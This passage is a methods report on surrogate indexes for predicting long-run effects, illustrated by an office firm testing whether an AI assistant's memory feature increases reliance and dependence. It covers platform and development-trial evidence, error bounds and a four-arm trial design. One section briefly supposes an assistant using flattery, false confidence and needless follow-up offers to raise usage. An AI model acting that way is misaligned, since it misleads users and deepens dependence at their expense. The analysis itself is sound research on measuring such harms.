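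The proximal estimates are much closer to the actual results, but they are imprecise. A 95% interval for the effect on earnings runs from about $1 to $32, which includes the standard index's estimate. The proxies are also questionable, because the method requires that the certificate not directly affect early employment, yet employers may hire people because they have one. Similarly, the firm's meeting count would be unsuitable if people used the assistant to summarize their meetings, since more meetings would then directly increase week-four reliance.

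The method also needs enough information about every important hidden cause. If both loneliness and free time affect dependence, two proxies for loneliness will not correct for free time. Two questions about loneliness in the same survey might not correct for loneliness either, because a bad mood that day could affect both answers, so their errors would not be independent.

Hung and Chen also split the Job Corps data at random, which made the two halves comparable, so the test does not show how the method performs when the records are old. The method still assumes that, among people with the same workload and starting characteristics, week-four reliance predicts month-12 reliance in the same way in the records and in the trial. A more reliable assistant or a weekly notification could change that relationship even if the firm measured workload perfectly.

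## How surrogate estimates have fared when long-run results were observed

A biased index can still lead a firm to the right choice, so people who report that the method works may mean different things. Suppose the firm's estimate for the memory version is +3.8 points and the true effect in month 12 is +9. The estimate has the right sign but the wrong size, and whether it leads to the right decision depends on the firm's rule. Launching the memory version would be right if the firm launches anything that increases reliance, but a mistake if it rejects anything that adds more than 5 points because it worries about dependence. An estimate can also be close to the true effect but have the wrong sign, for example if the estimate is +0.2 and the true effect is −0.2.

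### Two hundred tests at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, checked whether two weeks of data would have led to the same decisions as two months. The tests compared 1,098 versions of the algorithms that personalise the streaming service. The late outcome was a measure of each member's behaviour, averaged over 63 days. The index was a weighted sum of the same measure on each of the first 14 days, so it was an autosurrogate. The researchers learned the weights either from the same members' behaviour before the test or from another, similar test.

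The two-week index and the two-month result fell into the same category (significantly positive, significantly negative or not significant) about 95% of the time.

About 79% of the two-month results were not significant, so a rule that always predicted "not significant" would have agreed with them 79% of the time. This makes the reported agreement rate less impressive. Zhang and colleagues also report that about 86.5% of the index results were not significant. If so, the index and two-month results must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of versions, so these two percentages and the reported agreement rate cannot all be accurate.

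Agreement was lower for the versions that Netflix would have wanted to launch. Of the versions with a significantly positive index, 79% also had a significantly positive result at two months. The index identified 65% of all versions with a significantly positive two-month result. Relying on the index would not have led Netflix to launch any version whose two-month result was significantly negative.

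Missing a third of the good changes may be a reasonable trade for faster tests. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need to run about 53% more tests to make up for the missed changes, while two-week tests could allow up to four times as many tests. This assumes that extra tests cost almost nothing and that the additional ideas are as good as current ones.

The comparison was also a fairly easy test of the index. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the data behind the index included part of the outcome. Suppose a version raises viewing by 2 minutes a day for 14 days and then lowers it by half a minute a day for the other 49. Its average effect over the 63 days is still slightly positive, so launching it would count as correct even though it was reducing viewing by the end. Both results also came from the same members, so a group that happened to contain keen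 viewers would look good at both two weeks and two months.

The average difference between the index and the two-month result was close to zero, although large differences were more common than a normal distribution would predict. An average near zero does not show that individual estimates are accurate. If every estimate from the index were half the true effect, the errors would average zero as long as good and bad changes were equally common and equally large.

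Netflix later judged its launch rules by their total benefit. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company used 123 past tests to estimate the total gain each candidate rule would have produced in Netflix's main long-term measure. Missing one large improvement reduces this total more than missing several tiny ones. Netflix adopted a new short-term measure because of the results.

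### Nine trials in developing countries

Estimating the size of long-run effects has proved harder. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the surrogate index on nine randomised trials of programmes such as cash grants, deworming pills and psychotherapy. The trials followed people for five to 20 years.

In each trial, the researchers hid the late outcome and used the control group to learn how earlier survey results predicted it. They then predicted the outcome for both groups and compared the estimated effect with the real one. The historical sample came from the same trial, which made comparability as plausible as it could be, so this was mainly a test of surrogacy.

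The table gives the average error, in standard deviations of the outcome, for five ways of building the index, each with and without starting characteristics. For comparison, the average true effect was 0.105. The lasso is a regression that drops weak predictors. The M-lasso, which the researchers designed for this purpose, keeps an early measurement if it predicts either the late outcome or which group a person was in. XGBoost combines many small decision trees.

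| Method | Surrogates only | With starting characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Single best surrogate | −0.059 | −0.069 |
| All surrogates, linear regression | −0.049 | −0.064 |
| Lasso | −0.051 | −0.054 |
| M-lasso | −0.050 | −0.064 |
| XGBoost | −0.057 | −0.060 |

All ten versions gave estimates that were too low, and on average the index captured only about half of the true effect. The standard index also missed more than half of the effect on earnings in the Job Corps data. These results are much less encouraging than those of the job-training test in California, where the estimate from six quarters of data matched the true effect almost exactly.

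Bernard and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the early surveys missed some of the ways the programmes helped people. For example, deworming might raise later income through social skills as well as schooling, so a survey that recorded only schooling would miss part of the benefit. The second is that the models pulled their predictions towards the average. This is less convincing on its own, because predictions from even a perfect index vary less than real outcomes, without biasing the comparison between groups. Missing surrogates are therefore the more likely cause.

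Using every available surrogate instead of the single best one reduced the average error only from 0.059 to 0.049. Adding starting characteristics increased the error slightly. In the Colombian trial, for instance, children from wealthier homes were probably more likely both to attend high school and to go on to college. Leaving out wealth would give too much weight to high-school attendance, which would partly make up for the missing surrogates. Bernard and colleagues advise against relying on the two errors to cancel each other out.

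Indexes that predicted individual outcomes better did not give detectably more accurate estimates of the treatment effect, even though the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92. The office firm therefore can't treat a close fit to past users' records as evidence that its 3.8-point estimate is right.

The size of the error grew by an estimated 0.006 to 0.009 standard deviations for each extra year between the last surrogates and the outcome, but the data were also compatible with no increase. Complex programmes had a larger average error than simple ones (−0.093 against −0.016), though with only 16 treatments to compare, this could also be due to chance. If the difference is real, surrogate estimates may have larger errors in studies of assistants, which can change beliefs, habits and skills at once.

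Bernard and colleagues suggest treating an estimate from the index as a reasonable lower bound on a positive effect. The bound is not strict, because the error varied from case to case and the estimate was sometimes too high. The suggestion suits people who hope for a large effect, such as a charity deciding whether to fund a programme. But an estimate that is usually too low is dangerous for a firm that wants to limit dependence, because the firm may not realise how large the effect is.

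### How a wrong size can lead to good decisions

The Netflix and development results are compatible, because an index can miss much of an effect and still identify most of the changes worth making. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, examined this in simulations comparing seven methods under 11 sets of conditions. In most of these conditions, the analyst already knew the late outcome for some participants, as happens when people join a trial over several weeks and the first to join finish before the rest. The analyst used those participants' data to set the index's weights.

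The table shows results from trials of 10,000 people in which part of the effect bypassed the surrogate. The analyst knew the late outcome for 20% of the people.

| Share of effect bypassing the surrogate | True effect | Average index estimate | 95% intervals that contained the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 95% |
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.15 | 68% |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 2% |
| 60% | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0% |

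The estimate hardly changed as the true effect more than doubled. A firm that launches anything with a positive effect would still make the right decision from the estimate in every row.

Chen also tested prediction-powered inference, which makes the same predictions but corrects them using the people whose late outcomes are known. Its intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time in every row. When surrogacy held, its typical error was about twice that of the index, because the correction adds noise. The office firm could not make this correction in week four because it would not yet have month-12 outcomes from its own trial.

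Comparing the two estimates can reveal that surrogacy has failed, but it often misses failures large enough to make the index's intervals unreliable. With 10,000 people, the intervals were already unreliable when 9% of the effect bypassed the surrogate, but the comparison did not detect the problem in most trials until that share reached 37%. With 100,000 people, those figures fell to 3% and 16%. A bigger trial makes the failure easier to detect, but it also narrows the index's intervals, so smaller errors can make them misleading.

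Chen found the same problem in real data from an email campaign with 64,000 customers. The emails brought more people to a shop's website and raised the share of visitors who made a purchase from 5.4% to 6.4%. An index based on visits did not capture the second effect, so it underestimated the increase in purchases by 25%. When Chen repeatedly hid 80% of the purchase records at random, the comparison gave a warning only 11% of the time. Visits and purchases came from the same two weeks, so this tested surrogacy without a long time gap.

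Chen simulated a company that ran 200 small experiments and launched every change with a significantly positive estimate. The changes affected the long-run outcome only through the surrogate. Using the index, the company missed 40% of the gain available from perfect decisions, compared with 74% using prediction-powered inference. It missed 36% using an even simpler method, which multiplied the effect on the surrogate by a single conversion factor. The less noisy methods did better because the company detected more of the small improvements with them.

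The index became riskier when 10% of the experiments had effects opposite in sign to those the surrogate indicated. Its loss rose to 55% of the possible gain, and harmful launches rose from 0.23 to 3.16 per 200 experiments. Prediction-powered inference still lost more of the gain, at 72%, but led to only 0.35 harmful launches. The better choice depends on how bad a harmful launch is, and a company can withdraw an unpopular button more easily than it can restore its users' lost skills.

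### How often effects change sign

The best available evidence on how often early and late effects have opposite signs is the August 2026 statement by Sigerson and colleagues, which combines published studies with the experience of 26 workshop participants. Most participants did not consider such reversals a common problem. The statement cites a 2012 Microsoft paper whose researchers found no experiment in which a significant result in one direction became significant in the other. The participants also thought that published accounts exaggerate the problem, since a reversal makes a more interesting story than a stable effect.

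They also broadly agreed that the autosurrogate is often hard to improve on. But they mostly judged it by whether the early and late results had the same sign or statistical significance, which is an easier standard than estimating the size of the late effect correctly. The late outcome is sometimes an average that includes the early period, as at Netflix, which also makes the two results more likely to agree.

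Trials of assistants fit this pattern reasonably well. Early figures for the warm chatbot's lead in engagingness and for weekly Copilot use had the right sign but were much too large. The autosurrogate did worse in the Replika trial, where payments had kept use of the chatbot equal to use of the word games.

The workshop participants named several situations in which an autosurrogate may perform poorly. One is a new product or a radical change to an old one, which would include an office's first assistant. Another is an outcome with no obvious short-term version. Whether someone can cut back on using an assistant is one such outcome, because few people will have tried by week four.

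### Changes that looked better or worse at first

The participants reported that reversals are more common with changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive monetisation in games, and changes to pricing. Aggressive monetisation raises revenue until players leave. In pricing, Airbnb found that a bias related to how far ahead people book can give early and late effects opposite signs.

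The most detailed published cases concern quality and notifications. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the second and third cases in the table, and Sigerson and colleagues also cover the other two.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | Less time on Facebook | More time after a year |
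| Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking for a random group | About 0.4% more items seen after one month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time than a holdout group after three months |
| Bing deliberately gave less relevant search results | More effort spent rewording searches | Fewer return visits |

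Facebook's data scientists continued the notification experiment for a year because they expected satisfied users to eventually use the site more. According to their account, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), use gradually recovered and then exceeded the comparison group's.

The Bing case differs from the others because its short-run and long-run results are for different measures. People searched harder for the same information, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Return visits may never have risen. An index in which extra searching counted as good would have given an estimate with the wrong sign, whereas an autosurrogate based on visits might only have underestimated the decline.

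In all four cases, a change affected activity immediately and people's willingness to come back more slowly. People respond to a notification or a sensational headline straight away, but they take longer to learn that the notifications are rarely worth opening or that the videos are disappointing, much as Google's users took months to learn to ignore poor ads. The early measure also counted activity that people may not have valued, such as rewording a search that should have worked the first time.

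The same thing could happen with an assistant. Suppose a new version ends each answer by offering to do a related task. The offers immediately raise the share of tasks people hand over by 3 points. But users gradually learn that the extra work is poor, and this eventually lowers the share by 5 points, half of it within the first eight weeks. The total effect is +1.5 points at week 4, −0.2 at week 12 and −1.9 after a year. A four-week trial would give the wrong sign for the long-run effect, and so would an autosurrogate based on that trial.

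### Whether reliance on an assistant would reverse

Many changes to an assistant probably resemble the ordinary cases. If a version is faster or works with more kinds of file, people are likely to use it more in both week four and month 12. Habit and lost skill tend to add to the early effect, so the main danger is underestimating the long-run effect. The invented effect of try-first, for example, doubles between week four and month 12.

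A change to the quality of answers is more like the case of YouTube's tabloid videos. Flattery, false confidence and unnecessary follow-up questions could raise early use while making the assistant less worth using. Use would later fall only if users noticed the problem. Viewers soon know when a video was bad, but users may never discover that the assistant put a wrong figure in a report. Reliance might then stay high, and the early estimate would have the right sign for the long-run effect on reliance even though the change was harmful.

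Dependence could also prevent a reversal. Facebook's and Bing's users could respond to a worse service by visiting less, but Carla has already tried and failed to use her assistant less, so a fall in its quality might reduce her trust without reducing her reliance. The lack of a reversal in usage would then be weak evidence that the assistant was serving her well.

Reversals seem more likely when the early and late measures track different things, as in the Bing case or when a school uses assisted practice scores to predict unaided exam results. The predicted long-run effect could then have the wrong sign even if reliance on the assistant followed a steady trend.

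### What the long-run record covers

Nearly all the platform evidence concerns how much people use a service or how much money it makes. Netflix found that relying on the index would not have led it to launch any significantly negative version, but it judged versions by its own measure of engagement, so one that made people unable to stop watching would have counted as a success. The nine development trials measured outcomes closer to people's welfare, such as income and depression, but none involved a digital product. Several of their treatments, including some of the cash grants, were one-off, while an assistant continues to affect its users.

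Another limitation is that a 63-day test could have detected a reversal only if it happened fast enough to outweigh the early gain in the average. Facebook's users took up to a year to respond to fewer notifications, and the fall in activity in its quality experiment came between one month and two years, according to published accounts. Reversals may seem rare partly because most tests end before a slow one could appear.

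Long trials are also a selected group. Sigerson and colleagues note that platforms usually reserve them for their most significant changes, and that little systematic evidence is public about how effects develop. Some of the best-known numbers come from books. Cunningham and colleagues take the two-year Facebook result from a book by Horwitz and the YouTube figures from an interview in another book. In development economics, researchers usually return for a long follow-up when the early effects were large and seemed likely to last. Bernard and colleagues think this makes late outcomes easier to predict in their nine trials than in a typical trial, so the index might have missed even more of the effect in typical trials.

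## Bounding the error and designing a better trial

Surrogate estimates often miss part of the effect, so the firm should not report 3.8 points as if chance were the only source of error. It can state how wrong the surrogacy assumption might be and calculate the resulting range of effects. It needs month-12 results from a trial of its own to narrow that range much.

### How large a direct effect would change the answer

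Suppose two groups of people have the same surrogates and starting characteristics, but one group has the memory version and the other has the old version. Let c be the largest plausible gap, in either direction, between their average reliance at month 12. All past users had the old version. If their records correctly predict what trial participants would do with it, the index omits this gap entirely, and the true effect lies between 3.8 − c and 3.8 + c.

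| c | Range for the true effect | Why the value matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.6 to 5.0 | The effect could reach the firm's 5-point limit |
| 3.0 | 0.8 to 6.8 | The effect is still positive |
| 3.8 | 0.0 to 7.6 | The sign is in doubt |

The sign is in doubt only if c is at least 3.8. But if the firm rejects any version that adds more than 5 points, a direct effect of just over 1.2 points would change its decision. Reporting these break-even values is often more useful than defending a single value of c, since readers can judge whether an effect of that size is likely.

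The ranges leave out two other errors. If the right weight on week-four reliance could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 instead of exactly 0.6, the estimate could be off by another point in either direction. A standard error of 0.7 adds about 1.4 points in either direction. With c at 3, adding all three allowances gives a range from −1.6 to 9.2. This range is cautious because the three errors are unlikely to be at their worst together.

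Athey and colleagues derive a narrower range for cases where comparability holds. They multiply c by the average of the second factor in their surrogacy-bias formula, a weight that shrinks as the surrogates better predict which version each user had. With the weight of 0.64 from the earlier example, a c of 3 gives a range from 1.9 to 5.7. The firm cannot use this range, because its old-version records violate comparability whenever there is a direct effect. Records from both versions would hardly narrow the firm's range. If week-four reliance has a standard deviation of 25 points across users, a 5-point rise is little help in predicting who had which version, and the weight based on reliance alone would be about 0.99.

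An analyst who won't choose a value for c can still bound the effect, because a share must lie between 0% and 100%. In the GAIN job-training data, with six quarters of surrogates, these limits gave a range of −18.6 to 12.4 percentage points without assuming surrogacy, and −7.6 to 19.4 without assuming comparability. Both ranges include the actual effect of 6.4 points, but also zero. The remaining direct effect estimated from the full data was only 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.8. An analyst who had known to set c at 2 would have had a range no wider than 4.1 to 8.1 points.

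### When the whole distribution helps

Athey and colleagues also state that if the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data cannot rule out any effect once surrogacy fails. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is too pessimistic when comparability holds. Past records then show how much the late outcome varies among people with the same surrogates, which limits how far apart the two versions can be.

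Suppose the surrogates explain 36% of the variance in month-12 reliance, and reliance among similar users still has a standard deviation of 20 points. In the most extreme case, everyone with the memory version is in the top half of this distribution and everyone with the old version is in the bottom half. The halves of a bell curve average about 16 points above and below its centre, so the direct effect cannot exceed 32 points in either direction. That gives a range from about −28 to 36 points, which is too wide to help the firm.

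The method is more useful for milder failures. The analyst states how strongly the version and the late outcome are associated among people with the same surrogates, using Kendall's tau. Tau ranges from −1 to 1, and surrogacy requires it to be zero, meaning no association. In a simulated trial with equal arms, the index had the wrong sign only when tau was below about −0.55. When one arm had 90% of the participants, a tau of about −0.41 was enough to make the sign wrong in one common model of the association.

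If people with the new version have higher late outcomes on average than others with the same surrogates, whatever the surrogate values, the index underestimates the effect and gives a lower bound. The firm can't safely assume this, because lost skill would raise reliance on the memory version while mistakes in client reports would lower it. In data from an anti-poverty programme in Pakistan, Fan and colleagues found that relaxing the surrogacy assumption often reversed the sign of the estimated effect.

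### Using evidence on learning to choose c

The firm could base c on how much users still have to learn after week four. A same-version follow-up or a staggered start can measure the effect of what they have learned so far. In the earlier example, that effect was 2 points, and another 2 to 4.8 points remained, depending on how fast users learn. Old-version records cannot predict learning that is specific to the memory version, so c should be at least 4.8 unless the firm knows that its users learn quickly. With c at 4.8, the range is −1.0 to 8.6. If there is good evidence that further learning can only raise reliance, the range is 3.8 to 8.6.

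The nine development trials provide a rough check. On average, the index captured about half the true effect in those trials. If it also captured half here, the true effect would be 7.6 points, which requires a c of 3.8. But the average error in those trials was only about 0.05 standard deviations, or 1.3 points on the firm's scale. Development programmes are also a weak guide to office software.

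The firm should write down c and its reasons before it sees the estimate. Otherwise it could pick a value just small enough to preserve the result it wants.

### Newer methods and the data they need

Several recent methods still rely on the problematic assumption that the treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the short-term measures. *Adaptive experiments with observational data* (2026) describes how to adapt a trial as data arrive to estimate a long-run effect more efficiently, but it assumes both surrogacy and comparability. The proximal index of Hung and Chen corrects for hidden causes such as workload, but it assumes no direct effect.

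Once some participants have reached month 12, the firm can drop that assumption. In *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026) start with an estimate that doesn't require surrogacy and compare it with more precise estimates that do. They add each estimate's variance to its estimated squared bias and choose the estimate with the smallest total.

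Suppose the estimate is 5 points (standard error 1.8) without surrogacy and 3.8 points (standard error 0.9) with it. The method uses 3.8 because chance could easily explain the difference. If the estimate without surrogacy were 9 points, the method would use 9. With these standard errors, it uses the surrogacy estimate when the gap is at most about 2.2 points, so it can miss a moderate violation of surrogacy. In simulations with 1,000 people, its 95% intervals contained the true effect too rarely when violations were moderate, but this problem disappeared with 20,000 people.

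The same paper includes an example from an HIV trial with 2,139 participants. The outcome was a count of immune cells at week 96, missing for 37% of people, and the surrogate was the same count at week 20. Assuming surrogacy roughly halved the estimated effect and reduced its standard error from 9.2 to 3.9. Liu, Levis and colleagues had reason to distrust this estimate, so its greater precision was not a good reason to prefer it.

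A firm with many completed trials can measure the index's past errors. In *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, Stijven and Gilbert (2026) treat each trial as one observation, with an effect on the index and an effect on the late outcome. The firm can use the relationship between these effects to calculate a prediction interval for the effect on the late outcome in a new trial. The interval allows for both differences between trials and chance errors within them.

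If past late effects were scattered around their predictions with a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval around 3.8 would run from about −0.4 to 8.0. If that standard deviation were estimated from only five trials, a standard correction for small samples would widen the interval to at least −2.9 to 10.5.

The method requires individual records of surrogates and late outcomes from every trial, and the trials must come from the same population as the new trial. Stijven and Gilbert applied it to COVID-19 vaccine trials from 2020 and 2021. They warn that the conclusions may not extend to vaccines that work differently or to other variants of the virus.

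The DoorDash method needs less detail about each trial but more trials. Hartog and colleagues use only the average effect on each day, so the company does not have to keep individual records. They tested the method by using the first 50 to 140 trials to predict the next 50. It was more accurate than surrogate methods that used averages for each arm, but they lacked the data to compare it with the ordinary surrogate index. Adding older trials doesn't always help, since they may no longer resemble new ones. The method does not yet provide prediction intervals.

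| Method | What it needs | Can the office firm use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Range based on c | A defensible limit on the direct effect | Yes, at week four |
| Sensitivity analysis (Fan and colleagues) | Past records that satisfy comparability | Only if the records include both versions |
| Choice between estimates (Liu, Levis and colleagues) | Month-12 results for part of the trial | When the first participants reach month 12 |
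| Meta-analysis (Stijven and Gilbert) | Individual records from many similar long trials | No |
| Collection of experiments (Hartog and colleagues) | Average daily effects from dozens of long trials | No |

Few long trials exist, so most firms are limited to the first row for now. If firms shared their results, the last row could become practical sooner than the fourth, because daily averages don't include individual users' records. The trials would still have to test similar changes and measure reliance the same way.

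### A trial with four arms

Platform experts whose views Sigerson and colleagues collected say that even a few long trials are enough to check an index. The office firm could run one such trial with four randomly assigned arms. The month-12 figures below are invented.

| Arm | Version | Share of tasks handed over in month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Memory version for 12 months | 49.0% |
| Return | Memory version for four weeks, then the old version | 42.3% |
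| Late start | Old version for two months, memory version from month 3 | 48.0% |
| Old | Old version for 12 months | 40.0% |

The long-run effect is the difference between Keep and Old, which is 9 points. The index's estimate was 3.8 points, which is 5.2 points too low. A trial with only these two arms would show the size of the error but not its cause.

To test comparability, the firm compares people in the Old arm with past users who had the same week-four surrogates. If the firm predicts 40% for this arm from the records and its members hand over 40%, the average prediction is right. The firm should also check whether the weights are the same in both groups, since errors in them do not cancel.

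The Return arm tests whether the week-four surrogates capture the effect of the first four weeks. People in this arm and in the Old arm use the same version from then on, so the index should predict the difference between them. It predicts 3.8 points, but the actual difference is 2.3. If the Old arm has shown that the records are still accurate, outdated records cannot explain the gap. The index may have counted lasting differences in workload as habit. People may also have been annoyed at losing the feature, so the firm should let them keep a copy of their project notes.

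The Keep and Return arms differ only after week four, so the 6.7-point difference between them is the effect of continued use. No week-four measurement from old-version users could have included this effect. The index overestimated the effect of the first four weeks by 1.5 points and left out the 6.7 points from the rest of the year, so its estimate was 5.2 points too low.

The Late start arm shows whether the early effect depends on the date. The firm compares this arm with the Old arm after four weeks of memory use, then checks the result against the Keep arm's effect in the first month. If the effect was 5 points in month 1 but 8 points at the end of month 3, the season or a model update may have made the feature more useful. By month 12, the Keep arm has had two months' more exposure than the Late start arm but is only 1 point ahead, so the effect is probably levelling off. The firm could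 also use the monthly records to check Markov methods.

These comparisons require a large trial. With 1,000 people in each arm, the difference between the actual and predicted effects in the Return arm would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, so chance could explain the 1.5-point gap. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, the firm would need about 2,800 people in each arm. If it can run only two arms, it should choose Keep and Old. Return is probably the best third arm to add.

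### What to measure and when

| Measure | When | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Use: share of all tasks handed to any assistant | From four weeks before the trial to month 12 | Everyone |
| Acceptance of planted errors | Week 4 and months 3, 6 and 12 | A new random sample each time, then everyone in month 12 |
| Beliefs: expected serious mistakes per 100 answers | Before the trial, weekly to week 4, then monthly | Everyone |
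| Unaided performance on ordinary work tasks | Before the trial, week 4 and months 3, 6 and 12 | Everyone before the trial, new random samples during it, then everyone in month 12 |
| Difficulty stopping: a request to halve use for a week | Week 4 and months 6 and 12 | A new random sample each time, then everyone at the end |

Some measurements can change people's behaviour. A person who discovers in week four that they can no longer summarize a project unaided may start practising. Testing a different random sample each time leaves most people undisturbed, and the firm can compare tested with untested people to see whether the test affected later use. In month 12, it should first record ordinary use, then run the tests, and finally ask people to cut back.

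Testing 200 people in each arm might not be enough. A trial of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations in unaided performance, but the fraction and reading experiments found losses between 0.19 and 0.42. To use the week-four test as a surrogate in a later index, the firm would also need individual scores linked to month-12 reliance. It could separately follow the people it tested to collect this data.

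Planted errors should appear in practice documents, where a missed error cannot harm a client. The firm should tell people beforehand that some exercises contain deliberate mistakes. The warning may make everyone more careful, but it applies equally to all four arms.

The request to halve use is the closest test of Carla's problem. The firm should record whether people tried, how far their use fell, whether they finished their work and how soon they went back. It also needs to ask people what happened, to distinguish those who ignored the request because they saw no reason to cut back from those who tried and failed.

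### Dropout, model updates and cost

People who leave the firm have no month-12 result, unlike people who only stop using the assistant. Suppose 8% of each arm is missing for this reason. If their average reliance would have differed by at most 10 points from that of similar people who stayed, each arm's average could be wrong by up to 0.8 points, and the difference between arms by up to 1.6 points.

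The method of Liu, Levis and colleagues can adjust for missing results if, among people with the same version, surrogates and starting characteristics, the chance of a missing result doesn't depend on the late outcome. Adjusting for variables that predict reliance can make the estimate more precise, but adjusting for those that predict only who goes missing can make it less precise. In the Return arm, some people may switch to a rival assistant when they lose the memory feature, and they will seem to have become less reliant unless the firm counts that use.

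The underlying model will probably change several times in a year. Sigerson and colleagues point out that many long trials test a series of changes instead of one fixed treatment. The firm should usually release each general update to all four arms on the same day, so that memory remains the only difference between versions. The trial then measures the effect of memory under the sequence of models used that year. Freezing the model would keep the treatment fixed, but the firm would learn about an assistant it no longer offered.

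Updates to the memory feature itself are harder to handle, since they cannot reach the Old arm. The firm could delay each update by a few weeks for a random part of the Keep arm, which would give a short-run estimate of its effect. The firm also needs to prevent leakage between arms, because the old version changes too if the shared model is trained on conversations from memory users.

Long trials require engineers to maintain two versions and leave some people without a feature that may be better. The platform experts nevertheless thought that at least some long trials were often worth running, and at least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more. The office firm could release the memory version to other customers after four weeks, if the range of likely effects is acceptable, and keep the year-long trial running as a holdout. If a year is impossible, three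 months is still better than one. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, estimates with missing surrogates were more reliable when the trial was longer.

### Prolonging an exposure that may cause dependence

The case for the trial depends partly on what would happen without it. If the firm would otherwise give everyone the memory version, a randomized trial exposes fewer people to it for the full year and makes any harm more likely to be detected. If the firm already has strong evidence of dependence and doesn't plan to launch, exposing thousands of people for 12 months only to measure the harm more precisely is much harder to justify.

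Participants should know that the trial measures lost skill and difficulty stopping. They should be able to leave at any time. When an employer supplies the assistant, staff may feel unable to refuse, so managers should not see who declined or how anyone scored on the unaided tests. People who have lost skills will need practice and time to recover them, and the firm should budget for that before the trial begins.

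The firm should also agree on a stopping rule in advance and let people who do not benefit from a launch decide whether to stop. For example, they might end the Keep arm's exposure if its unaided scores are a set amount below the Old arm's at month 3 or 6. Usage alone would be a poor trigger because dependence can keep it high.

Stopping early protects participants, but it prevents the firm from measuring the effect of continued use at month 12 and adds to the shortage of long-run data on harmful changes. The firm can reduce this problem by continuing to follow everyone after it withdraws the memory version and by publishing the results up to that point. The follow-up would also show whether people recover their skills.
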